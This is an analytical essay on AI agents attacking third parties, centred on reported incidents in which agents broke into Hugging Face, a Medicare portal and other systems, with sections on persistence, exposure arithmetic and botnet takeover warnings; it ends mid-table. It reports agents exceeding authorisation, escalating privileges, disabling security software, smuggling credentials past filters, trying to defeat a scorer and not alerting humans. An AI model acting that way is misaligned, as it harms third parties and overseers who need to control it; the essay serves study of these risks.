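This holds for any detection rate *d* below 5/7, or about 71%. In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave many of its agents tasks of this kind, and about 700 agents attacked another company.

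The argument that people draw from such cases is simpler than the one about convergent goals, because the agent needs no aim beyond its task:

1. Developers train agents to keep trying until they have finished a task.
2. Sometimes the permitted means fail, and another means that might work runs through a system belonging to somebody else.
3. An agent can know that using this system is against the rules and still give the rule too little weight.

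An agent may therefore attack a third party that neither it nor its user has anything against. Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, makes this point about the July attack, writing that the agents did not "want power" but gained access and resources to solve the test problems they had been set.

Few would dispute premise 1, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use. The July attack is the best public evidence on the other two premises.

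### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs, including each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

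OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of practice software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The instructions required agents to get in through a particular flaw and told them they would fail if they used any other. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks can't be done that way. This was unintended, because it is often hard to tell beforehand whether a flaw is serious enough to let anyone in.

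OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas in a place where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unapproved message board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks, and submitting those strings would have been enough to pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and come to believe that a scorer would also read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had cheated to get its string. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check. The agents spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, and broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn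 how it worked.

The agents first gained access to some Hugging Face accounts on 10 July and got much further in on the 11th. By early 12 July they had reached private databases. A large share of them then stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th.

The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". The company also said it had found no evidence of changes to its public models. WIRED reports that the agents also got into other parties' accounts and services.

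### The reasons they gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and record every reason each agent gave for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
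| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues sorted the 100 agents by main motive, and none of their categories was hostility towards Hugging Face. They estimate that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Only about 30% were mainly looking for the answers to the test, although news reports mostly gave that as the explanation for the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they didn't have time to check the sorting in detail.

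The agents' interest in Hugging Face also seems to have depended on how useful it was. One of the main organisers on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test, and sent other agents to find out. When they found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face would have had no reason to lose interest then. The agents also didn't use their internet access to get away from OpenAI. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout.

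The argument is too simple in assuming that an agent wants only to finish its own task. Many agents shared discoveries that could not help their own score. Some believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the hidden string, and volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might teach the others something. One agent with a very large budget still left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and agreed to end its run early.

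Training may explain part of this. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport also mentions reports that the model was tuned towards cooperation, which would make the messages less surprising. Whatever its origin, the habit of helping other agents can give an agent a motive to attack something of no use to its own task.

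This could greatly affect how often agents attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that one task in 10,000 gives an agent a reason to break into a hospital. An agent working alone has a 0.01% chance of having such a reason. In a group of 700 agents with different tasks, the chance that at least one has such a reason is 1 − 0.9999^700, or about 7%. If the others would join in as readily as agents did in July, the whole group then has a motive.

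### What the agents knew

The agents' reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was not part of the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," where HF stands for Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the test was meant to include attacking Hugging Face. The attack is a clear case of overreach because the agents apparently understood that it wasn't allowed, even though a false belief about the scorer gave them much of their reason for it.

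Many agents also questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in.

At least one agent refused to take part after it came across another agent's activity and judged it malicious. A second agent kept taking part and gained the ability to restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using, but it chose not to disrupt them because of the ethical risk. In a third case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

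So the agents had scruples but applied them inconsistently. The veto protected a stranger from an unwanted email while hundreds of agents were breaking into the company that hosted the stranger's data. No agent told a human what was happening, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. One of those thought that reporting wasn't its task, and another asked itself, "We can notify? No user."

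The 90% figure covers only agents that had found the message board, where they met hundreds of others working on the attack, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents in general attack a third party. OpenAI had started at least 20,000 agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. That percentage could understate how willing agents are to attack, because most of the others presumably never found the board and so never had to choose.

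The evidence for the findings on motive has some unusual weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that the agents made while testing ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

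Most of these weaknesses affect the counts more than the general finding. The agents expected a scorer to read the record of their actions but seem to have given little thought to people reading their reasoning, so they had no obvious reason to write a false motive there. A chain of thought can still be an incomplete account of why a model acts, but the agents' behaviour fits their stated reasons.

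### The Medicare portal and other cases

OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something in the Hugging Face case, but in June 2026 one of its agents broke into a government portal during what Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes as a health research task. The portal held statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

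Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that the agent reached four government systems in all. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. An agent doing a health research task would have had much less reason to mistake the portal for a practice target than one taking a hacking test. This case is therefore harder to explain by a mistaken belief, although the agent's reasoning would be better evidence of what it believed.

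Mistaken belief played a much larger part in the incidents Anthropic disclosed. PBS News reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems three times. According to CSIRO, Anthropic had asked the agents to carry out cyber evaluations and told them they were in a simulation, but they had access to real systems by mistake. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, but reasoned that the systems could still be part of the exercise and carried on attacking.

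That model is a borderline case. It had been told that nothing was real, so its attack is weak evidence that it would knowingly harm anyone. But it had also noticed a reason to doubt this, and it decided to continue. A careful human tester with the same suspicion would have stopped and asked. An agent that doesn't stop to check is dangerous whenever its developer makes a mistake, even if it has no bad motive.

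In a similar incident, one of Meta's models breached another organisation's systems during an evaluation, after a wrong setting gave it internet access. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* attributes the breach to the faulty test environment and says that the model did not break out by itself. A model in that position could easily mistake any system it can reach for part of the test. If this one did, the incident was closer to an accident than to overreach.

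Cheating on security tests is also common when no outsider gets hurt, as the UK AI Security Institute found in its own evaluations.

All this may show only what happens when companies train models to hack and then test them at it. To try to rule that out, the AI security company Irregular tested agents that had ordinary office jobs. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes three experiments in the simulated network of an invented company. The agents' standing instructions didn't mention security or hacking, but they did include encouragement of a kind companies often use, such as telling the agent that a task is urgent and must be completed.

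In the first experiment, a lead agent had to retrieve information from the company's internal wiki and gave the job to a second agent, which got an "access denied" message. The lead agent did not accept this as a reason for failing. Under growing pressure, the second agent bypassed the restriction and fetched the document. In the second experiment, an agent managing a backup server had to download a file, but the security software blocked the file because it was malicious. The agent gave itself higher privileges, disabled the security software and completed the download.

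The third experiment is weaker evidence about the agents' own initiative because a malicious user asked for the harmful result. Two agents were drafting social media posts, and the user asked them to include login details from an internal document. One agent objected at first, but the other persuaded it that management had approved the post, and they smuggled the details past the company's filter. This was misuse, although the agents came up with the method themselves.

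Irregular reports that agents behaved like this in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which is too vague to serve as a rate. Everything was simulated, so if the agents were mistaken about that, they took a simulation to be real, the opposite of the mistake in Anthropic's case. An agent that guessed it was in a simulation might have been less careful than it would be in a real company. Irregular does cite a real case from February 2026, in which a coding agent trying to stop a web server ran into a login barrier, found another way to take full control of the machine, and used it without asking.

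The mildest example involves a gym class rather than company secrets. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's place, and it cancelled a stranger's. This happened in real use, so the agent had no test to confuse with reality. The harm was trivial, but it came about in the same way as in the larger cases, because the stranger's place stood between the agent and its goal.

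### Negligence, instructions and safeguards

Others share Guerrero-Saade's view that the Hugging Face attack resulted from negligence. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf blames OpenAI for sidelining "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the attack. Alex Zenla, co-founder of a cloud security firm, told WIRED that OpenAI's lack of paranoia seemed "kind of reckless". In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus calls the company's monitoring very weak.

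The chronology in Wijk and colleagues strengthens the charge. In late June, agents took control of one of OpenAI's internal systems and left messages for one another there. On 4 July, their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused a number of tests, dealt with the weakness it had found and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were in contact again.

But negligence can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's isolation was equally weak for all the agents and one still refused to join. The difference lay in how each agent weighed the attack, which is a question of motive. The July attack required a combination of poor isolation, impossible tasks, and agents that put success ahead of a rule they understood. Fixing any one of these would probably have prevented the attack or made it much smaller.

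Some people who blame negligence also object to the language used. Fortune (2026) argues that phrases like "going rogue" suit technology companies, because the public may hold people less responsible if it thinks agents act on their own initiative. The warning is fair, but a company that trains an agent, sets it an impossible task and supervises it poorly is responsible for what follows, even if the agent picked the victim.

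Others deny that the agents departed from their instructions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it", and Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, says it acted to achieve its defined objective. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. The instructions support Hobbhahn, since they allowed only one route, which did not include Hugging Face. Woodward and Mogull are right that the agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, but that is also the claim made in the argument about assigned tasks.

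Live Science observes that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents involved a model deciding by itself to attack random targets. Dray Agha, a security specialist quoted there, compares the models to a "literal-minded intern who breaks the law to finish a spreadsheet faster". An agent that attacks to complete its task will choose targets that seem useful, so we would expect it not to attack at random. The lack of random attacks is still evidence against general hostility, and it suggests that any given agent poses no danger to most organisations.

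The conditions of the Hugging Face test were also unlike ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the automatic filters (classifiers) that block dangerous hacking. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unusually persistent research model that the company never meant to release and has since deactivated. Both are good reasons not to apply July's numbers to the agents customers use today.

Classifiers are weaker evidence about motive, because they stop an agent from carrying out an attack without changing what it was trying to achieve. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had neither left out the research model's usual training to refuse harmful requests nor made the model specially to misbehave. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, though with its classifiers on.

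### When a hospital lies in the path of a task

On the argument in this section, an agent would attack a power station only if doing so helped it finish its task. Some commentators draw broader warnings about infrastructure from these incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) warns of greater risk to utilities and hospitals if defenders ignore the attack, and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer told PBS News that agents could bring "institutions that people rely on to a halt". Neither explains why an agent with a task to finish would attack such targets.

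The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held information about their test. The Medicare portal held health statistics, which an agent doing health research would obviously want. Organisations that hold data, accounts or computing power are therefore the most exposed to agents working elsewhere. Hospitals fit that description quite well, because agents working on medical research, insurance or drug development have reasons to look for patient data. A waterworks or a substation has little that an outside agent could use, so tasks should lead agents there much less often.

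Mistakes don't follow this pattern. When a test environment is faulty and an agent believes that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, the victim depends on which systems the fault lets it reach. A hospital would be no less likely to be harmed than any other organisation of the same size and visibility. How often this happens depends mainly on how carefully companies set up their tests.

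The most direct way for an agent to harm critical infrastructure is from the inside, while doing its assigned work. An agent that maintains a water company's servers or manages a hospital's appointments works on systems that critical infrastructure depends on. Irregular's backup agent is the closest parallel. It had a legitimate job on the machine and removed a safety measure that blocked that job. An agent at a waterworks might meet an alarm that keeps interrupting an update, or a rule that a person must confirm each change to a pump. It could have a motive to bypass the safeguard just to finish routine work, and it wouldn't need to break in from outside.

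An agent that gains access to a system may not cause an outage. In most of the known incidents, agents took information or went where they weren't allowed, and the systems they entered kept working. The agent that declined to restart Hugging Face's machines had a moral objection to disrupting them. But OpenAI's outage on 4 July shows that agents can bring down a system they rely on by using it too heavily. Hospital staff who discovered an intruder might also take the records system offline while they checked it, which could harm patients even if the agent meant no harm.

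The public record is too small to show how often tasks lead agents to critical infrastructure. The disclosures about OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta involve about six outside organisations: Hugging Face, the Australian government, three in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's. Even if none of the six had been running critical infrastructure at the point of entry, and they were a random sample of victims, the true share of infrastructure among victims could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because the cases come from the few companies that looked for them and published them.

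Companies can make such cases rarer by changing the tasks as well as by improving containment. In the example at the start of this section, an agent with an impossible task received no reward for following the rules. If its developer gave it a reward of 60 for correctly reporting that the task couldn't be done, the forbidden step, worth at most 50 after the aversion, would never be the better option. Irregular similarly recommends telling agents explicitly when to stop. But an agent rewarded for reporting impossible tasks might report every hard task as impossible, and the developer would need to know which reports were true. ExploitGym could only estimate how many of its tasks were impossible.

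## What changes when agents run for days or weeks

The attack on Hugging Face took five days, so agents that stopped after ten minutes could not have carried it out. An agent might also acquire a reason to attack during a long run, even if it had none at the start.

### Four things called persistence

People use the word "persistent" for at least four properties, and an agent can have one without the others. The simplest is running for a long time. An agent that spends three weeks moving a company's files to new servers is persistent in this sense, even if it only makes simple choices.

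An agent can carry information from one session to the next even if each session is short. A language model keeps nothing between sessions on its own, so developers let agents write notes and read them when they start again. An agent that works for ten minutes every morning and begins by reading yesterday's notes could follow a single plan for a year.

An aim can also outlast the agent that first had it. Suppose the freight company's agent hands its work to a fresh copy, or to a different model, with the message "keep looking for more servers". The new agent may never learn about the calculation that made the servers useful, but it now has the aim.

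A long-running agent is most alarming when people try to shut it down and fail. The agent might resist, run on computers they can't reach, or have copies they don't know about. Researchers use the term "rogue deployment" for agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment that nobody can shut down is a much bigger problem than one that people can stop once they notice it.

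Companies sell long running times and memory as features of their agents. A report that an agent worked for two weeks is evidence only that it ran for a long time, and someone may have been able to stop it easily at any point.

### What a time horizon measures

The figure people cite most often when they discuss long-running agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as

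P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1/2.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon would grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the older pace and about tenfold at the newer one.

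Despite its name, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR says it isn't the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 27 hours might take an agent an afternoon. METR would also treat a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

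A long task requires an agent to keep pursuing a goal, but the tester supplies that goal and the run ends with the task. The result therefore doesn't show whether the agent would carry the goal into its next session, pass it to a copy, or keep pursuing it after someone cancelled the job. A model with a time horizon of a month could still stop when told to.

A 50% success rate is also too low for some purposes. The 2025 paper found that the horizon for 80% success was roughly five times shorter than the horizon for 50%. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and the same curve gives 98% success only on tasks of about 18 minutes. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. An attack doesn't necessarily need that reliability, since an attacker who fails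 unnoticed can try again. An agent pursuing a secret aim for weeks may well need it, because a monitor that catches one mistake could end the effort.

The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

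The writer Ramez Naam makes a harsher criticism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. One estimate, reconstructed from other benchmark scores, put the horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes at 80% success.

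Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume from the "27 hours" figure that an agent can complete any 27-hour job. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and a waterworks with out-of-date drawings is a messy environment. The comparison is less reassuring about harm, because an agent that fails at most of its long tasks could still do damage while trying.

### How a long run could supply a motive

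Training on long tasks favours agents that hardly ever give up when they meet an obstacle. Suppose a task contains 200 obstacles. An agent that gives up at each one with probability 1% finishes the task only 0.99^200, or about 13%, of the time, while an agent that gives up with probability 0.1% finishes about 82% of the time. On a task with two obstacles, the same agents would finish 98% and 99.8% of the time, so training would favour the more persistent one only slightly.

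Some obstacles are there on purpose. A software fault and a refusal of permission may look much the same to an agent, because each can appear as a message that something didn't work. If training rewards only finished tasks, it rewards getting past both. Developers can correct this by including long tasks in which the right response is to stop and ask. That seems feasible, but the tasks would need to cover a great variety of prohibitions, including some that nobody wrote down.

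More time also makes instrumental goals more worthwhile. In Carlsmith's example, a coding task is due in ten minutes, so the agent has no time to break into other computers and benefit from them. Suppose instead that getting extra computers takes 10 hours and doubles the agent's speed. This saves time only if the task would otherwise take more than 20 hours. A 100-hour task, for example, would take 60 hours, with 10 spent getting the computers and 50 doing the work. A longer run also gives the agent more chances to find options it hadn't considered, such as an unfamiliar server.

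Staying in operation also matters more on a long task. Someone will almost certainly restart the machine during a three-week job, which is unlikely during a ten-minute one. The agent could normally deal with this by saving its work and resuming afterwards, without resisting the restart, just as it could ask for more computers if it needed them. A longer task also gives overseers more chances to notice if an agent is hiding something. If they have a 10% chance of noticing each day, the agent's chance of going unnoticed for three weeks is 0.9^21, or about 11%.

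Agents can also pick up aims from each other, as they did on the message board during the Hugging Face attack, and so gain motives that don't come from their own tasks. Shared notes can pass on aims in the same way over time. If "keep looking for more servers" stays in a file after the freight company has cancelled its calculation, any agent that reads the file may adopt that aim, even though it no longer serves anyone.

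A goal written in a file is easier to find and remove than one that training has built into a model, because people can read the file and delete the line. But someone has to read the file first, and agents can write far more than their overseers have time to read.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Even a very low rate of harmful choices adds up over enough runs. If each run has probability *p* of containing one, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful choice in *n* runs is

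1 − (1 − p)^n

With an invented rate of one in a million, the results are as follows:

| Number of runs | Expected harmful choices | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |

If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful choice, a million independent runs will produce one on average. Sometimes they will produce two or three, and a little more than a third of the time they will produce none.

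The length of a run matters as well as the number of agents, because a week-long run contains many more decisions than an hour-long one. Suppose agents make an average of one harmful choice per million hours of running. A thousand agents working for an hour have a 0.1% chance of making at least one. If they work around the clock for two weeks, they run for a total of 336,000 hours and the chance rises to about 29%. This assumes a constant hourly rate, but the rate might fall as an agent settles into a routine, or rise as it runs out of permitted ways to finish its task.

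None of this shows that agents have motives. If *p* is zero, every entry in the last two columns of the table is zero too. But to be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester would have to watch about 3 million runs under the relevant conditions and see nothing harmful.

### When agents influence one another

The formula assumes that runs are independent. That is doubtful even for agents that never communicate, because thousands of them may be copies of one model with the same flaw. Suppose a million runs come in 1,000 groups of 1,000, and all the agents in a group make the same choice. If each agent's chance of a harmful choice is still one in a million, so is each group's. The chance of any harmful choice then falls from 63% to about 0.1%, but if one does happen, 1,000 agents make it at once.

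The average number of harmful choices is one in both cases. With independent agents, a company would expect scattered small incidents that it could learn from. With identical agents, it would probably see no incidents until all the agents in one group made a harmful choice together, and before then it could reasonably conclude that its agents were safe.

Communication can raise the average as well. Suppose each agent that makes a harmful choice persuades *r* others, on average, to join in, and each of those persuades *r* more. If *r* is below 1, one initial choice leads to an average total of

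1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When *r* is 0.5 the total is 2, and when *r* is 0.9 it is 10. If *r* is above 1, the total can keep growing until there are no other agents left to persuade or somebody separates them. The chance that an attack starts in a million runs is still 63%, but the attack is likely to be much larger when *r* is higher.

Influence can also work in the other direction, since an agent that objects may persuade others to stop. Which effect is stronger would depend on the agents and on what they read first. Testers have to run agents in groups to find out, because they can't estimate *r* from a single agent's behaviour.

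### Amodei's warning of a persistent botnet

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls the Hugging Face attackers a "fanatically devoted collective" and says that a swarm with similar misalignment but greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage (Amodei, 2026). He fears that within 6 to 12 months, such agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet with a "persistent botnet", a network of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, though the Associated Press's summary says only "billions".

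Amodei bases the short timetable on his claim that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He also denies that the attack was one company's failure, pointing to similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He uses the warning to argue that companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

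If the time horizon METR measures keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach between about 55 and 180 hours during Amodei's window of March to September 2027. The highly autonomous cyber-capable agents that security researchers worry about would match ten experienced hackers working for several months. Three months of such a team's work is around 5,000 hours, which the trend wouldn't reach until early 2029. The comparison is crude, because agents can divide up the work, and thousands of them together might do things that no single agent could.

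The motive is harder to extrapolate. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer they expected to face, although Amodei describes their targets as unrelated to their task. Agents that want to learn about a scorer have no obvious reason to maintain a botnet after the test. In the July attack, agents stayed active for a long time and aims passed from one agent to another. The attack didn't show that agents could survive a determined attempt to shut them down, which is the sense of "persistent" that matters most for a botnet.

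Security specialists raised other objections. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, who thinks taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet runs across many separate networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover hard to picture. Dhamani would rather ask what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel calls a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that such predictions leave out the steps from concept to reality.

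Dhamani's argument about variety is persuasive for the internet as a whole, but variety offers less protection against a smaller disaster because so many organisations use the same few products. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1% of Windows computers but still disrupted hospitals.

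Another objection is that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep going once it has infected its machines, but a swarm of agents needs models and the computers to run them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, the training organisation, told Sabin that this puts "a clear leash" on a swarm. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off. An open-weight model removes that control, but somebody still has to pay for the computing.

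John Thickstun's point that the best models need massive data centres supports Lee. Thickstun told Ortutay that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that one of these models could replicate itself on other systems. Then people might shut a model down in one place only for it to appear in Russia, out of their reach.

Aguirre's answer to this kind of objection is that an agent might run on a cloud computing provider's machines, Ortutay reports, either paying for the service or leaving the bill to people who don't know it is there. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said of the developer. The agent could then spread by hacking more hardware or finding money, for example in Bitcoin.

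Renting computing power would be expensive for a swarm. AISI's fastest run on its hardest network lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, or just over $9 an hour. At that rate, a thousand agents running around the clock would cost about $226,000 a day and more than $80 million a year, and someone would probably notice a theft on that scale. Ten agents would cost about $2,300 a day, which a stolen account might cover for some time. The constraint Lee describes is therefore tight for the swarm Amodei describes but much looser for a small group, and a small group might be enough to disable one poorly defended hospital.

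The data centre argument has a similar gap. A large data centre serves many users at once, so a single copy of a model presumably needs only a small part of one. A closed model would also have to obtain a copy of itself from its developer's computers, or keep using the developer's service from outside, where the developer could cut it off. An agent might avoid both problems by passing its aim to an open-weight model, though it would lose some capability. According to Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, cited by Sabin, some human attackers have already switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

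Malicious software that agents write doesn't have this limit, because it can spread without them and needs hardly any computing power once released. Sabin reports that researchers at Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts. But such a worm is much closer to the Morris worm than to Amodei's swarm, because it has no motive and can't change its plans.

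An agent looking for computers to run on would also have little use for most critical infrastructure, because hospitals and waterworks rarely own the specialised chips that large models need. A botnet of agents could still disrupt them while spreading, as the Morris worm disrupted universities, or because the agents wanted something else those organisations held.

### Do long runs make agents less coherent?

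A botnet that outlived attempts to remove it would need agents that kept working towards the same end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found some reason to doubt that they would. They asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by being "a hot mess", doing things that serve no goal at all. To find out, they ran models repeatedly on the same problems and divided the errors into two parts:

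error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right answer. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so it has a bias of 0, a variance of 16 and an incoherence of 1. Both have the same total error, but only the first misses in a consistent direction, as a model with a hidden aim might.

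Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and frontier models they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, though this varied between experiments. The researchers concluded that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If so, an agent losing track of its task at a waterworks would be a greater concern than one planning to attack the plant.

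RobertM (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM objects that larger models were more coherent in most of the paper's settings, and that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs misleadingly from the everyday one. Under the paper's definition, a model's incoherence can indeed rise even when its bias and variance both improve. If its squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance falls from 4 to 2, its incoherence rises from 20% to 67%.

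The measure may also miss the kind of purpose that matters here. The freight company's agent might try a hospital in one run, a university in the next and a cloud provider in a third. Its actions would vary a great deal even though it was always trying to get more computers. Under Bennett's unity condition, using many different means to one end shows that an agent has a goal. The tests also measured errors on tasks that people had set, so they give only indirect evidence about a goal the agent had picked up for itself.

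Agents that work together may behave more consistently than any one of them alone. If four agents make independent estimates and average them, the variance falls to a quarter, but any bias they share stays the same. A group that checks its members' work could therefore make fewer random errors and still be consistently wrong in the same way. Agents that copy one another's mistakes would benefit much less.

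Still, models become less predictable when they reason for longer, and this lowers the likelihood of a sustained attack more than that of a brief one. An agent could take a hospital's records offline with one bad decision, but keeping them offline for a week would require many effective decisions while staff tried to restore them.

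## What tests and incident records show about motive so far

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the broadest attempt to find out what agents pursue in practice, which arguments about goals, tasks and long runs can't establish. It covers agents that four AI companies were using internally.

### Inside four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and how each company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and published a joint assessment. METR assessed whole companies because agents can cause trouble inside a company long before the public hears of them.

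METR wanted to know whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. To find out, it had to work out when agents knowingly go beyond their limits and what they are trying to gain. The answers also matter for attacks on infrastructure, even though a rogue deployment might never affect a power grid or a hospital.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws its evidence on motive from published incidents, incidents that companies reported privately, cheating in METR's own tests, the incentives that training creates, and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions (even egregious ones)" to complete the task or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

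### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention.

| Where METR got them | Incidents |
|---|---|
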